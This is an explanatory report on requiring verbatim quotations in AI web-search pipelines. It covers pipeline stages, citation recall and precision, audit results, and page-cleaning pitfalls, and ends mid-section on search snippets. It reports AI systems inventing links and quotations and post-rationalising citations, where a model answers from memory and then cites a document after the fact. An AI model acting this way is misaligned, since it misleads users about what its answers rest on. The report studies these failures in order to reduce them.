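# Verbatim quotation as a defence against hallucination in AI web search

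## How unsupported statements get into answers drawn from the web

AI web search answers a question in prose, whereas an ordinary search engine returns a list of links. A program called a web-search pipeline searches the web, fetches some of the pages it finds, condenses them, and has a large language model (the kind of text-generating system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) write an answer with citations. The one most people encounter is Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above Google's search results. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) cites a Google figure of more than 2 billion users. "Deep research" agents are slower, more thorough pipelines that can run dozens of searches before returning a long report with links throughout.

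The links are there so that readers can check the answer. Quite often the check fails because the cited page does not exist or does not contain what the answer attributes to it. Unsupported content is any statement that the pages used do not back up, even if it is true.

### One question, from search to answer

Suppose that in March 2026 someone asked such a system whether Artemis II, NASA's crewed lunar flight of April 2026, would orbit the Moon. The right answer was no, because the plan was to loop around the Moon and return to Earth.

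The pipeline first turns the question into a query, the few words it sends to a search engine. A language model usually writes the query, and the wording can bias the outcome. For example, "Artemis II lunar orbit date" presupposes an orbit and will tend to bring up pages that use the word loosely.

A search returns a list of results, with a title, an address and a line or two of preview text for each page. The page with the answer may be missing from the list, or a page about the wrong year may be at the top. In an example from Xu and colleagues, an AI Overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the end time for the 2026 Oscars, but the source containing that time was about the 2025 ceremony.

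Next the program fetches the pages, strips out menus and adverts, and saves the rest as the stored text. Some sites block automated visitors, some show only their opening paragraphs to non-subscribers, and pages such as weather forecasts change by the hour. If the sentence about lunar orbit is missing from the stored text, no later stage can use it, and a language model may fill the gap with what it learned in training.

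A page reader, often a smaller model than the one that writes the answer, then condenses each fetched page into a short extract or summary for the question. It can change "loop around the Moon" to "orbit the Moon", which looks harmless but alters the meaning. It can also easily drop hedges and dates.

The writer is the last stage, which composes the final answer from the extracts that the page readers return. It works from these extracts and not from the pages, so a page reader's mistake reaches it as if it were evidence. The writer can also combine facts from two pages into a sentence that neither supports, add a detail from memory, or put the wrong link after a correct sentence. Unless the program copies the link from its own list of fetched pages, the model generates the link as text and can make it up.

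Xu and colleagues found that a Google AI Overview described Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, although the cited material included the words "will not land on the moon or even go into lunar orbit". They could see only the finished answer and the pages, so they could not tell which stage introduced the error. Researchers can inspect the individual stages of open-source systems. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) liken passing material between stages to a game of telephone. They found that nearly every stage made many mistakes, except those that condensed a single document.

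### Four errors that are easy to confuse

In the broad sense, a language model hallucinates when it makes up anything false. This report uses a narrower sense that is more useful for web search, in which a model hallucinates when it makes a statement that the material it was given does not support, even if the statement is true. For example, one AI Overview in the sample of Xu and colleagues named AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival, but none of the cited pages mentions AXS. AXS may sell them, but a reader can't confirm that from the cited pages.

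The crudest error is citing a source that does not exist, such as a web page nobody ever published. A program can catch most of these by requesting the address, but many dead links once led to real pages. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish these from invented addresses by looking up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They count an address as invented if the archive has no copy from any date.

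In the Artemis II case, the source was real but did not support the claim. The link works and the page is about the right subject, so only someone who checks the answer against the page will notice the problem.

A fabricated quotation is text presented as a quotation that does not occur in the source. In early 2025 BBC journalists reviewed four AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. According to Press Gazette, 62 responses quoted the BBC, and the journalists found eight quotations that differed from the cited BBC article or did not occur in it. In a summary reproduced by Nieman Lab, the BBC gives this as 13% of quotations. But 13% is eight divided by the number of responses, so the share of altered or fabricated quotations is lower if some responses contained more than one quotation.

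A pipeline can also faithfully report a false source. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes an FBI case against an Oregon man who allegedly used manipulated AI Overviews to help pass himself off as a professional American football player, and who with a partner allegedly took $1.3 million from dozens of women. In a case like this, the pipeline may correctly retrieve pages and repeat what is on them. Comparing the answer with the pages will not reveal that it is false, because the pages support it.

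### Copying and rewording

Every pipeline has to shorten what it fetches. Extractive summarisation selects passages from the source and copies them word for word, while abstractive summarisation puts the content into new words. Take an invented passage of the kind a news site might have run before the launch:

> Artemis II will carry four astronauts on a flight of about ten days. The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit, and the Moon's gravity will bend its path back towards Earth. NASA plans a landing for a later mission.

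An extractive summary for the question about orbit could be: "The spacecraft will not enter orbit around the Moon. It will pass behind the far side once, and the Moon's gravity will bend its path back towards Earth."

An abstractive summary could read, "Artemis II is a ten-day crewed trip past the Moon and back, with no landing. Its four astronauts will swing behind the far side once without going into orbit."

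Both versions are accurate. The abstractive version draws on all four sentences of the passage and the extractive version on two. A single careless paraphrase, such as "will orbit the Moon once", would make the abstractive version wrong. In two of the three real systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, the stage that condenses search results mixes the methods, returning both copied snippets and newly written summaries.

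### Citation recall and citation precision

Researchers usually score a cited answer with two ratios:

citation recall = (statements needing a source that their cited sources fully support) ÷ (all statements needing a source)

citation precision = (citations that support at least part of the statement they accompany) ÷ (all citations)

Here is a made-up answer of five statements that cites three pages, A, B and C. All five statements need a source.

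| Statement | Cited pages | What those pages support |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis II launched in April 2026. | A | All of it |
| It carried four astronauts. | A, B | All of it, on each page |
| It orbited the Moon. | B | Nothing |
| The flight took about ten days and was the first crewed one to the Moon since 1972. | C | The ten days only |
| NASA plans a landing on a later mission. | None | – |

The cited pages fully support the first two of the five statements, so citation recall is 2/5, or 40%. All five citations except the one after "orbited the Moon" support at least part of their statement, so citation precision is 4/5, or 80%. The last statement is true but lowers recall because it has no citation. Neither ratio measures completeness, which is how much of the relevant information in the pages reaches the answer, so a system can score 100% on both by giving a single safe, well-cited sentence.

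### How often deployed systems get it wrong

In an early audit of generative search engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang found in 2023 that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences, according to Rao and colleagues. Later studies differ a lot in what they count, so their figures should be compared with care.

In February 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar of the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools could identify the source of a news excerpt, for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. They took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and URL, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in its first three results. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries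 wrongly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. In its 200 answers, Grok 3 gave 154 citations that led to error pages. Each query ran only once, and identifying the source of an excerpt is a narrower task than answering a question from sources.

Rao and colleagues looked at links in a more ordinary setting, the answers of ten search models and research agents to 100 research questions. By their Wayback Machine test, 3% to 13% of the addresses had never existed, though the archive is incomplete, so some real pages will have been counted as invented. Between 5% and 18% failed to load for any reason. The two deep research agents together invented 10.7% of their links, against 4.8% for the eight simpler search models. Google's agent accounts for that gap, with 13.3% against 3.5% for OpenAI's. Invented links at least seem easy to fix. When the researchers gave three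 newer models a tool for testing addresses, the models used it to correct their own answers, and the share of confirmed dead links fell below 1%.

Checking whether a working link supports the answer takes more effort. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union with the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. They found at least one significant issue in 45% of answers, serious sourcing problems in 31% and major accuracy errors in 20%, according to Journalism.co.uk in *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*. Press Gazette reports that the share of answers with significant issues ranged from 30% for Perplexity to 76% for Gemini. These are rates per answer, so one bad sentence is enough for an otherwise sound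 answer to be counted as flawed.

Xu and colleagues counted individual claims instead. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they sent Google 55,393 trending queries, which produced 7,583 AI Overviews, of which they could check 7,491. A language model split these overviews into 98,020 claims, compared each with the full text of the pages the overview cited, and classified 11.0% as unsupported. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7%, and disagreed with each other on 1.4%. Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98; in the other two, the model had been too lenient.

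The one-in-nine figure is probably somewhat high, because the researchers did not collect social media and video pages. If those pages support every contradicted or unmentioned claim in the overviews that cite them, the rate falls to about 5.3%. Weather queries also added false alarms, because forecasts had often changed by the time the crawler fetched them. The true rate for this sample seems to be between 5% and 11%. Better sources would not obviously lower it, since Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of the cited sites was largely independent of how accurately Google reported them.

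Deep research agents look much worse. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) ran 14 language models in a research agent on 130 queries and had a model judge compare each cited sentence with its page. For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a page on the right topic, but the page supported the facts in the sentence in only 39% to 77% of cases. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls, such as web searches, from 2 to 150, the supported share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

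These figures differ from Google's partly because the counting rules differed. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page the overview cited, even if the support was loose. Onweller and colleagues tested each sentence separately against every page cited for it, and failed it if the judge was uncertain. They also treated a link at the end of a passage as a citation for all the uncited sentences before it. An accurate sentence that combined facts from two pages could therefore fail against both. The drop with more searching is harder to attribute to the rules, because they stayed the same throughout.

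The verbatim quotation defence requires the page reader to return exact quotations from each page, and a program checks whether each one occurs in the stored text. The writer must then tie each statement in the answer to at least one quotation that passed.

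## Why requiring quotations should reduce fabrication

The case for this rule consists of five separate claims, and a pipeline can gain from some of them without the others:

- A program can check whether a string of characters occurs in a page, but it can't reliably check whether a paraphrase is faithful.
- A model that copies from a page in front of it has less room to draw on what it remembers from training.
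- If the system may state nothing without a quotation, it has to abstain when it finds nothing to quote.
- A reader can check a quotation faster than a paraphrase.
- Exact text does not drift as it passes from one stage to the next.

All five are plausible, but each depends on a premise that can fail.

### Three ways past the rule

An unsupported statement can reach the reader in only three ways. It may have no quotation attached, its quotation may not occur in the stored text, or the quotation may occur there but not support the statement. The examples below use the invented news passage about Artemis II from the previous section.

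| Way past the rule | Example | Can a program stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| A fabricated quotation passes the check | "Artemis II will enter lunar orbit", which the passage does not contain | Yes, by exact comparison or by inserting the text itself |
| A real quotation fails to support the statement | "The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once", attached to a claim that it will orbit the Moon once | No |
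| A statement gets through without a quotation | A bare claim that Artemis II will orbit the Moon | Yes, if every sentence needs a quotation |

The shares of statements in these three groups add up to an upper limit on unsupported content:

unsupported statements ≤ statements with a fabricated quotation that passed + statements with a real quotation that fails to support them + statements with no quotation

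The true figure can be lower, because a page may support a statement that has a bad quotation or none.

Fabricated quotations are the easiest kind of fabrication to stop. A program can reject any quotation that it doesn't find in the stored text, or designers can have software copy quotations from the source instead of having the model write them. The software developer Simon Willison describes Matt Yeung's Deterministic Quoting, in which quotations are copied straight from the source documents into the answer without the model rewording them. Anthropic sells a similar feature. According to its *Citations* page, the system splits a document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to the ones that support its answer, and software turns the pointers into text. Anthropic guarantees that the pointers are valid, but not that the sentences support the answer.

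A program can also stop unquoted statements easily if the rule covers every sentence, by deleting any sentence without a quotation. But most answers contain some sentences that need no source, such as "There are two parts to this question". If the designers exempt those, picking out the factual claims takes judgement. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to do this. Its checks correspond to the three routes in the table: whether a claim has a quotation, whether the wording matches the source, and whether the quotation supports the claim. Developers who use built-in citation features still need to check for missing citations. Anthropic warns that when they extract a list of fields from a document, a field may come back without one.

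String comparison can't detect a real quotation that doesn't support its statement. A person or a model has to read the two together and judge whether the quotation supports the statement. Requiring quotations makes that job smaller, because the judge compares the statement with a sentence or two instead of a whole page.

### Checking strings and judging paraphrases

*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* shows how different the two kinds of check are. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) takes a false statement that a Taylor series is a finite sum of terms, cited to a calculus textbook that defines it as an infinite sum. A program can tell whether the link works by requesting the address and reading the server's status code. To tell whether the textbook supports the statement, something has to notice that "finite" and "infinite" are opposites. (Even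 string matching needs some care here, because a program that ignored word boundaries would find "finite sum" inside "infinite sum".)

Several studies suggest that automatic judges of paraphrase are still shaky:

- In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), the best of six model judges reached 84% balanced accuracy at spotting unfaithful summaries, where guessing would give 50%. The test used articles on which earlier detectors had disagreed, so it was harder than normal use.
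- *Faithful by Design* (2026) scored summaries of clinical trials with a cheaper kind of model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The best such score correlated only weakly with human ratings of faithfulness (r = 0.30), and the scores did worst on unsupported claims. An invented detail that contradicts nothing in the source can still score well.
- *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 label 160 items, and concluded that such labels can back up human ones only on the easiest dataset, which had short factual answers.

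*Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) advises treating any single verifier's verdict as uncertain. It lists known faults of model judges, such as favouring their own output and contradicting themselves on a second run.

However, in Xu and colleagues' audit of Google's AI Overviews, human checkers agreed with nearly all of the model's verdicts. A good model may therefore judge ordinary claims well enough for many purposes, and string matching has less of an advantage than it did a few years ago. Matching still takes very little computation and gives the same result every time.

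The unstated premise is that checking whether the quoted words are on the page can replace checking whether the page supports the answer. The two checks are nearly equivalent when the answer consists entirely of quotations, but if the writer paraphrases the quotations, somebody still has to judge the paraphrase.

### Quoting first and citing afterwards

The claim about memory has some direct support. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined six models' answers to 839 questions, each with a supplied text, using a dataset that marks unsupported words. The models that copied more from the text had fewer unsupported words. With only six models, this could simply mean that better models also copy more, but the researchers then trained models to prefer heavy copying, using 365 examples. On a test in which the supplied text contradicts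 what a model is likely to remember, the trained models scored 12 to 25 percentage points above the best alternative. Training hardly changed their internal representation of the text but seemed to lower their confidence in their own memory, as the claim predicts.

However, the claim assumes that the model selects the quotation before it forms the answer. A language model generates text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before, so the order matters. The probability of producing a given quotation and answer splits up differently in each case:

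quoting first: P(quotation | question, page) × P(answer | quotation, question, page)

citing afterwards: P(answer | question, page) × P(quotation | answer, question, page)

When a model quotes a source before answering, the quotation helps shape the answer. If the model adds the quotation afterwards, it can't have had that effect. The model may have used the page, or it may have answered from memory and then looked for a passage that fits. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz et al., 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind model trained to quote its sources, which writes the claim before the quotation.

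A model can retrieve a page before writing but not use it until it needs a citation, so retrieving first is not the same as quoting first. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) reports that 58% of methods that use outside evidence retrieve it before the model writes, and 18% retrieve it after.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes post-rationalisation, in which a model answers from what it already knows and then finds a document to cite. Suppose a model already knows that Berlin is the capital of Germany and has two documents, one stating this and one praising Berlin's nightlife. It may cite the nightlife document because it contains the word "Berlin". If it cites the other document instead, the citation is correct only by luck, since the model would have given the same answer without it. In the paper's experiments,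 up to 57% of citations were post-rationalised.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, ran a more careful version of the same test. They asked a small model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*, and it correctly named Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him. They then added four words from the model's answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the passage about Ledger was still available. The citation moved to the passage with the planted words for 9% to 15% of claims on three Wikipedia-based datasets, and for 3% on a dataset of web pages. These rates are well below the earlier study's 57%, but that study used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. Three search agents built on the same small model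 and trained with rewards for correct answers did no better.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside a model of similar size for the cause. They ran it once with a relevant document and once with an irrelevant one, then swapped pieces of its internal activity between the runs to see which pieces made it start a citation. Much depended on whether a name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal state at the moment it produced the answer mattered less than the researchers had expected, so citing seems to run alongside answering and not to follow from it.

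All three studies used numbered citations. Quotations would make the problem easier to see, because a model that cited the nightlife document would have to show the reader a sentence about nightlife.

The evidence is mixed on whether putting the quotation first gives better answers. In *Attribute First, then Generate*, Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) built a three-step system. The model first copies out relevant passages, and the program discards any it cannot find in the source. The model then groups the passages into one cluster per planned sentence, and finally writes each sentence from its cluster. On long answers to questions, an automatic judge found that the citations supported 79% of sentences, against 50% when the model wrote and cited in one step, and 89% in a variant that combined planning and writing. On summaries of several documents, the one-step method scored highest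 at 89%, against 80% for the three-step system and 73% for the variant. The summary comparison somewhat favours the one-step method, because it cited about nine times as much text per sentence, which made the cited text more likely to contain support.

Some results cast doubt on the benefit of quoting first. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared citing during writing with adding citations to a finished draft. Human raters found every claim properly backed in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards and 69% of those with citations written during the draft. But neither method quotes before writing, so this is weak evidence about quoting first. *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025) moved the citations ahead of the answer, and nearly all scores fell. However, the model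 wrote out its reasoning before both, so it may already have chosen an answer before citing anything. In *Lost in Interpretation* (2026), models chose largely the same evidence whether they wrote their explanation before or after it, with an average overlap of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

My reading of these results would be too confident if it rested on order alone.

Separating the stages probably matters more than the order of the text. In this pipeline the writer never receives the page, so the last term becomes P(answer | quotation, question). The writer's only other source of facts is its own memory.

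### When there is nothing to quote

If a model must support every statement with a quotation, it should leave out a fact it can't find or say that it couldn't find it. Without that rule, it might fill the gap from memory.

This reasoning depends on the page reader returning nothing when it finds nothing useful. Almost any page about Artemis II has some sentence about the Moon, and a model told to supply quotations can return whichever sentence is closest to the topic. That sentence passes the string check, and the writer may then treat it as evidence. In that case, the rule has only attached an irrelevant quotation to a statement that would otherwise have had none.

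Models also differ widely in how readily they abstain. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models with the same base the same passages and the same instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The models' abstention rates ranged from 15% to 52% of questions. Some of those abstentions will have been mistakes, because a model can miss a quotation that is on the page.

### Faster checks and exact copies

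Readers can find a quotation with their browser's search function, whereas to check a paraphrase they have to find the relevant part of the page and judge whether the two agree. Slobodkin and colleagues estimate that the much shorter citations in their system cut fact-checking work by more than half. But this helps only readers who check. Zhang and colleagues point to earlier research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of credibility. A quotation looks even more like proof than a link does, so it could make readers less careful.

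A statement's meaning can drift over repeated rewritings because small chances of error compound. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewriting preserves the meaning 97% of the time. After four rewritings, the meaning survives in about 0.97⁴, or 89%, of cases, and there is no way to detect at a later stage which statements have changed. If the statement is a quotation, a program can compare it with the stored text after every stage and detect any changed character.

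This argument assumes that the model copies its source exactly. Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, found that models often get a few words of a quotation wrong. They tried two remedies with small models. The first restricts the model while it quotes, so that it can only produce words that continue a passage in the source. The second lets the model write freely, then replaces any inexact quotation with the most similar passage in the cited document. On one dataset, replacement raised the overlap between a model's quotations and the correct evidence from 13 to 62 out of 100, and restriction raised it to 55. With a different model on biomedical questions, both remedies lowered the score.

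Exact words can also change meaning when quoted out of context. The quotation "It will not enter orbit" is useless or even misleading without the sentence that identifies "it".

### What developers recommend

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for people building on Claude, recommends quotation both as a first step and as a check on a finished draft. For documents of more than 20,000 tokens (roughly 15,000 English words), it advises asking for word-for-word quotes before the main task. In one example, Claude reviews a privacy policy by first extracting the relevant passages, or stating "No relevant quotes found", and then bases its analysis only on those passages. In another, Claude drafts a press release, looks for a quotation to support each claim, and replaces any unsupported claim with empty brackets.

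Only the privacy-policy prompt benefits from quoting first. The press-release prompt checks claims after the model has written them, so a claim from memory can remain if some passage looks close enough. Both prompts also rely on the model to do the checking, so a developer who wants a guarantee against fabricated quotations has to add a string check or use the Citations feature.

OpenAI's *Citation formatting* guide instead advises developers to label blocks of source text and have the model output the labels, which the developers' software turns into links or highlighted passages. For users who need to see the exact wording, the model can give line numbers, though OpenAI notes that this is harder for the model. The guide also advises developers to specify what the model should do when support is missing. This design avoids miscopied quotations, but the model writes each sentence before it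 cites the source.

### Arnold's proposal and the objection to it

The fullest informal case for having AI answer in quotations is Raymond Arnold's *Designing AI factual claims for "easy verification"*, a May 2026 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk. Arnold expects that AI systems will keep making things up and that later ones may mislead people on purpose. Arnold argues that existing citation links help little because they are a nuisance to open and most people rarely open them.

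Under the proposal, a system that receives a factual question would find a primary source and answer with an exact quotation, including enough context for the reader to interpret it. The interface would name the quotation's author and let the reader expand it into the full document with the passage highlighted. Fast, simple AI systems would check the transcription. A plain string comparison would do this better, and Arnold suggests that simple scripts could handle parts of the work. One aim is for every claim from an AI to come with a human who is responsible for it.

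Arnold also published a working version, a file of instructions for Claude called "Direct Quotes". The instructions are to give a one-line summary, a quotation, usually of two to six sentences, and a dated link to the source. If Claude finds no trustworthy original, it must say so and not guess at the wording. No program enforces these instructions.

A commenter objected that the approach seems to work only when the fact is already stated explicitly somewhere, at a level the reader can follow, and would not help when someone wants the model to explain, synthesise, summarise or reason. Arnold agreed, and added that most of what people want from language models is of this second kind. For these requests, he would have the model retrieve sources, write its synthesis, and then check it against the sources, which would be shown beside the text. The revised post adds that the system should label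 inferences to distinguish them from sourced claims, and that it might give a quick answer from memory while the search runs.

This reply keeps the advantage for readers but loses much of the rest. Checking a synthesis against its sources means judging whether they support it, which a string comparison can't do. A quick answer from memory also brings back the risk of post-rationalisation, unless the model that writes the later explanation isn't given that answer. Slobodkin and colleagues' system suggests a compromise, in which the model writes new sentences but bases each one on a small set of quotations. It answered questions well but was less good at summarising several documents, which is closer to the work the commenter had in mind.

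## Fetching a page and preparing text that can be quoted

A program checks a quotation by comparing it with the stored text, which is the pipeline's cleaned copy of the page. The page reader can't quote a sentence that cleaning removed, but it can quote a cookie notice that cleaning left in, and that quotation will pass the check. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReScraper* that no later model can undo the mistakes of a scraper, the program that pulls the text out of a web page.

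This stage takes in raw HTML, the code that a web server sends to a browser. Here is a cut-down version of an invented news page:

```html
<nav>Home | Space | Sport</nav>
<h1>Artemis II to loop around the Moon</h1>
<p>The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once,
<em>without</em> entering orbit.</p>
<aside>Subscribe for $1 a week</aside>
<script>trackReader();</script>
```

The output is one fixed text, which the pipeline saves with the page's address and the time of fetching:

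```
[1] Artemis II to loop around the Moon
[2] The spacecraft will pass behind the Moon once, without entering orbit.
```

Each block has a number, and each character has a position. If we leave out the bracketed labels and count from zero, "without entering orbit" starts at character 82 and ends just before character 104. Anyone who has the stored text can cut out those 22 characters and get the same words. These positions are only reliable while the stored text stays the same, so a second download should be stored separately instead of replacing the first.

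### From download to numbered blocks

The pipeline first downloads the page or asks a service for a copy. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* gives Claude the page's address, its text and the time of retrieval. It accepts only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, such as those in search results, so Claude can't fetch an address it has just made up.

Many pages arrive almost empty, and the browser fills them in by running scripts, small programs that come with the page. To get the text, a pipeline has to run the scripts too, which takes longer. Anthropic's web fetch tool doesn't support such pages. *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted* describes one developer's tests, in which a long tutorial came back as a title, a preview notice and a placeholder for a drop-down menu.

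Next the program removes menus, advertisements and code. The cleaner in *AICC* (2025) starts by deleting every script, style, header and sidebar element. This is usually harmless, but some news sites put the headline and date in a header element, so the page reader then has no date to quote. Scripts can also contain the article. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Index-based Approach for Efficient and Effective Web Content Extraction*, found this on a minority of pages. They pull out any such text before deleting the scripts and add it at the end of the page, so it loses its place in the article.

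The program then converts what is left to plain text or to Markdown, a notation that marks headings with a hash sign and emphasis with asterisks. Markdown preserves more of the page's structure, but it would turn the example into "once, \*without\* entering orbit", so a simple search for the quotation would fail unless the program first removed the asterisks.

Finally, the program splits the text into numbered blocks, roughly one for each paragraph, heading or list item. A model can then pick out a passage by its number instead of copying it.

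### How much of a page is text

Language models read text in tokens, which are usually short words or parts of longer ones and average about four characters in English. Chen and colleagues cite August 2025 figures from HTTP Archive, which tracks the size of web pages. The median page had about 870 KB of HTML, styles and scripts, or some 223,000 tokens. Styles and scripts made up about 96% of this, leaving about 9,000 tokens of HTML. At those sizes, a research agent that reads 100 pages would take in about 22 million tokens, or 900,000 if the styles and scripts were removed first.

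The saving is smaller when a program downloads only the HTML file, because many styles and scripts are in separate files. In the researchers' own tests, pages averaged over 70,000 tokens as raw HTML and almost 8,000 as Markdown, so cleaning still removed nearly nine-tenths of the tokens.

### What each cleaning method loses

Rule-based cleaners use features such as a block's length and how much of it consists of links to decide which blocks of a page to keep. They are fast and don't write new text. *PACE* (Liu and Srikanth, 2026) compared several of them on 71 articles from 16 news publishers. The best general-purpose one, trafilatura, kept 98% of the article text, and 93% of what it kept belonged to the article. Boilerpipe, an older one, scored 82% and 83% on the same two measures.

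News articles are easier to extract text from than most other web pages. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three popular rule-based cleaners on a large web crawl and filtered each cleaner's output in the same way. Of the pages that passed the filters in at least one version, 61% passed in only one. The filters kept or rejected whole pages, so the other two cleaners didn't necessarily lose the article, but their versions clearly differed a lot.

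Chunking with ranking is common in systems that search documents. The program cuts the page into pieces, turns each piece and the question into lists of numbers called embeddings, and keeps the pieces whose numbers are closest to the question's. This method doesn't distinguish the article from navigation menus. A cut can also separate "It will not enter orbit" from the sentence that names the spacecraft.

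Chen and colleagues tested this on Wikipedia pages that contained the facts needed to answer a question. Ranking kept 84% of the needed text, but that made up only 1.5% of everything it kept. Their model, IndexLM, reads the numbered blocks and outputs the numbers of the relevant ones. In the largest version, 37% of the selected text was needed, but the model found only 40% of the needed text. Its selections still led to better answers in a separate test on five sets of questions, with an average score of 55 out of 100 against 49 for ranking, probably because the answering model had less irrelevant text to read.

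The missing 60% matters more for quotation than those answer scores suggest. If the pipeline saves only the blocks that seem relevant to the question, any evidence it wrongly discards is permanently lost. It seems safer to store the whole article and let the page reader select from it afterwards.

For that job, the cleaner has to find the main content without a question to guide it. Chen and colleagues tested this on 62 pages on which people had marked the main content:

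| Cleaning method | Share of kept text that is main content | Share of main content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rules, HTML output | 9% | 83% |
| Simple rules, Markdown output | 34% | 94% |
| ReaderLM-v2, a model that writes the page out again | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-4B, a general model with a prompt to write out the content | 81% | 70% |
| IndexLM-4B, which outputs block numbers | 86% | 92% |

These rules were much cruder than trafilatura's, so the table probably undersells rule-based cleaning.

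For quotation, it matters more whether a model generates the cleaned text or selects it from the page. ReaderLM-v2 generates the page token by token, so it can change the wording. This is the worst error a cleaner can make, because an invented sentence becomes part of the stored text and will pass every later string check. IndexLM selects blocks for software to copy, so it can drop a paragraph but can't reword one. It is also faster, taking 0.8 seconds a page compared with 11.8 for ReaderLM-v2, because it outputs an average of 25 tokens instead of 2,308. *Dripper* (2025) similarly uses a small model to label parts of the page instead of generating text.

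Yu and colleagues' ReScraper combines the two. After removing menus and the like, the model chooses whether to keep, edit, delete or rewrite a page. The researchers built it to prepare training data, for which a fluent rewrite may be more useful than a messy original. In a quotation pipeline, however, a rewrite would make the string check meaningless. Editing also carries some risk, because it can delete words from the middle of a line. At worst it could remove a "not", and the reversed sentence would still match the stored text.

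### When the saved text is not the article

A site may respond to a program's request with a subscription offer, a consent screen or a robot test, and a careless pipeline will save that page as the article. A check for verbatim quotation would then accept "Subscribe to continue reading" as a quotation from the article. Liu and Srikanth met robot tests or access limits at three of their 16 publishers when they tried to collect extra pages, and Google Cloud's *URL context*, the guide to a tool that fetches pages for Gemini, lists paywalled content as unsupported. A program could catch many of these pages by comparing the saved text's title and length with the expected ones. This works less well when a paywalled page shows the first few paragraphs of the article.

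Truncation is harder to notice, since the saved text may be genuine. Anthropic's tool cuts off a page that exceeds the developer's token limit. In *Key Findings for Claude's Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, a limit of 5,000 tokens ended the text in the middle of a navigation link, before the tutorial began. A page reader given this text would correctly find nothing to quote, but the system might then wrongly tell the user that the page had no answer. The pipeline should therefore record that it cut the page.

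Cleaning a page can garble a table so badly that it would be better to drop the table. Suppose a table has a row for Artemis I, which carried no crew, and a row for Artemis II, which carried four people. If the cleaner reads down the columns instead of across the rows, the stored text becomes "Artemis I Artemis II 0 4". A program that checks quotations against this text will accept "Artemis II 0", which wrongly implies that Artemis II carried no crew.

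Li and colleagues found that jusText, a rule-based cleaner, generally removes tables, that resiliparse sometimes merges columns, and that trafilatura can lose the contents of cells. In Liu and Srikanth's tests on pages with many tables, trafilatura scored 0.46 out of 1 for recovering cells, and zero on one financial site. Their own system, which learns a separate set of rules for each site, scored 0.93. GPT-5.4 produced the reference tables, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the gap is large. Li and colleagues also found that jusText often leaves out computer code and that trafilatura removes its indentation, which in Python changes what a program does.

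PDFs store the position of text on a page and often don't record which words belong together. A word split across two lines may enter the stored text as "space-" and "craft", so a quotation containing "spacecraft" won't match until the program normalises both the quotation and the stored text. Scans may contain only pictures of text, and Anthropic's citation feature can't cite those scans. For other PDFs it gives page numbers instead of the character positions it gives for plain text documents, so a reader has to search a whole page for the quoted passage.

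### Search snippets in place of pages

A system may save time by answering from a snippet, the preview text in the search results, without opening the page. Search engines often cut snippets off mid-sentence or join pieces from different parts of a page, so a snippet can omit a qualification that follows.

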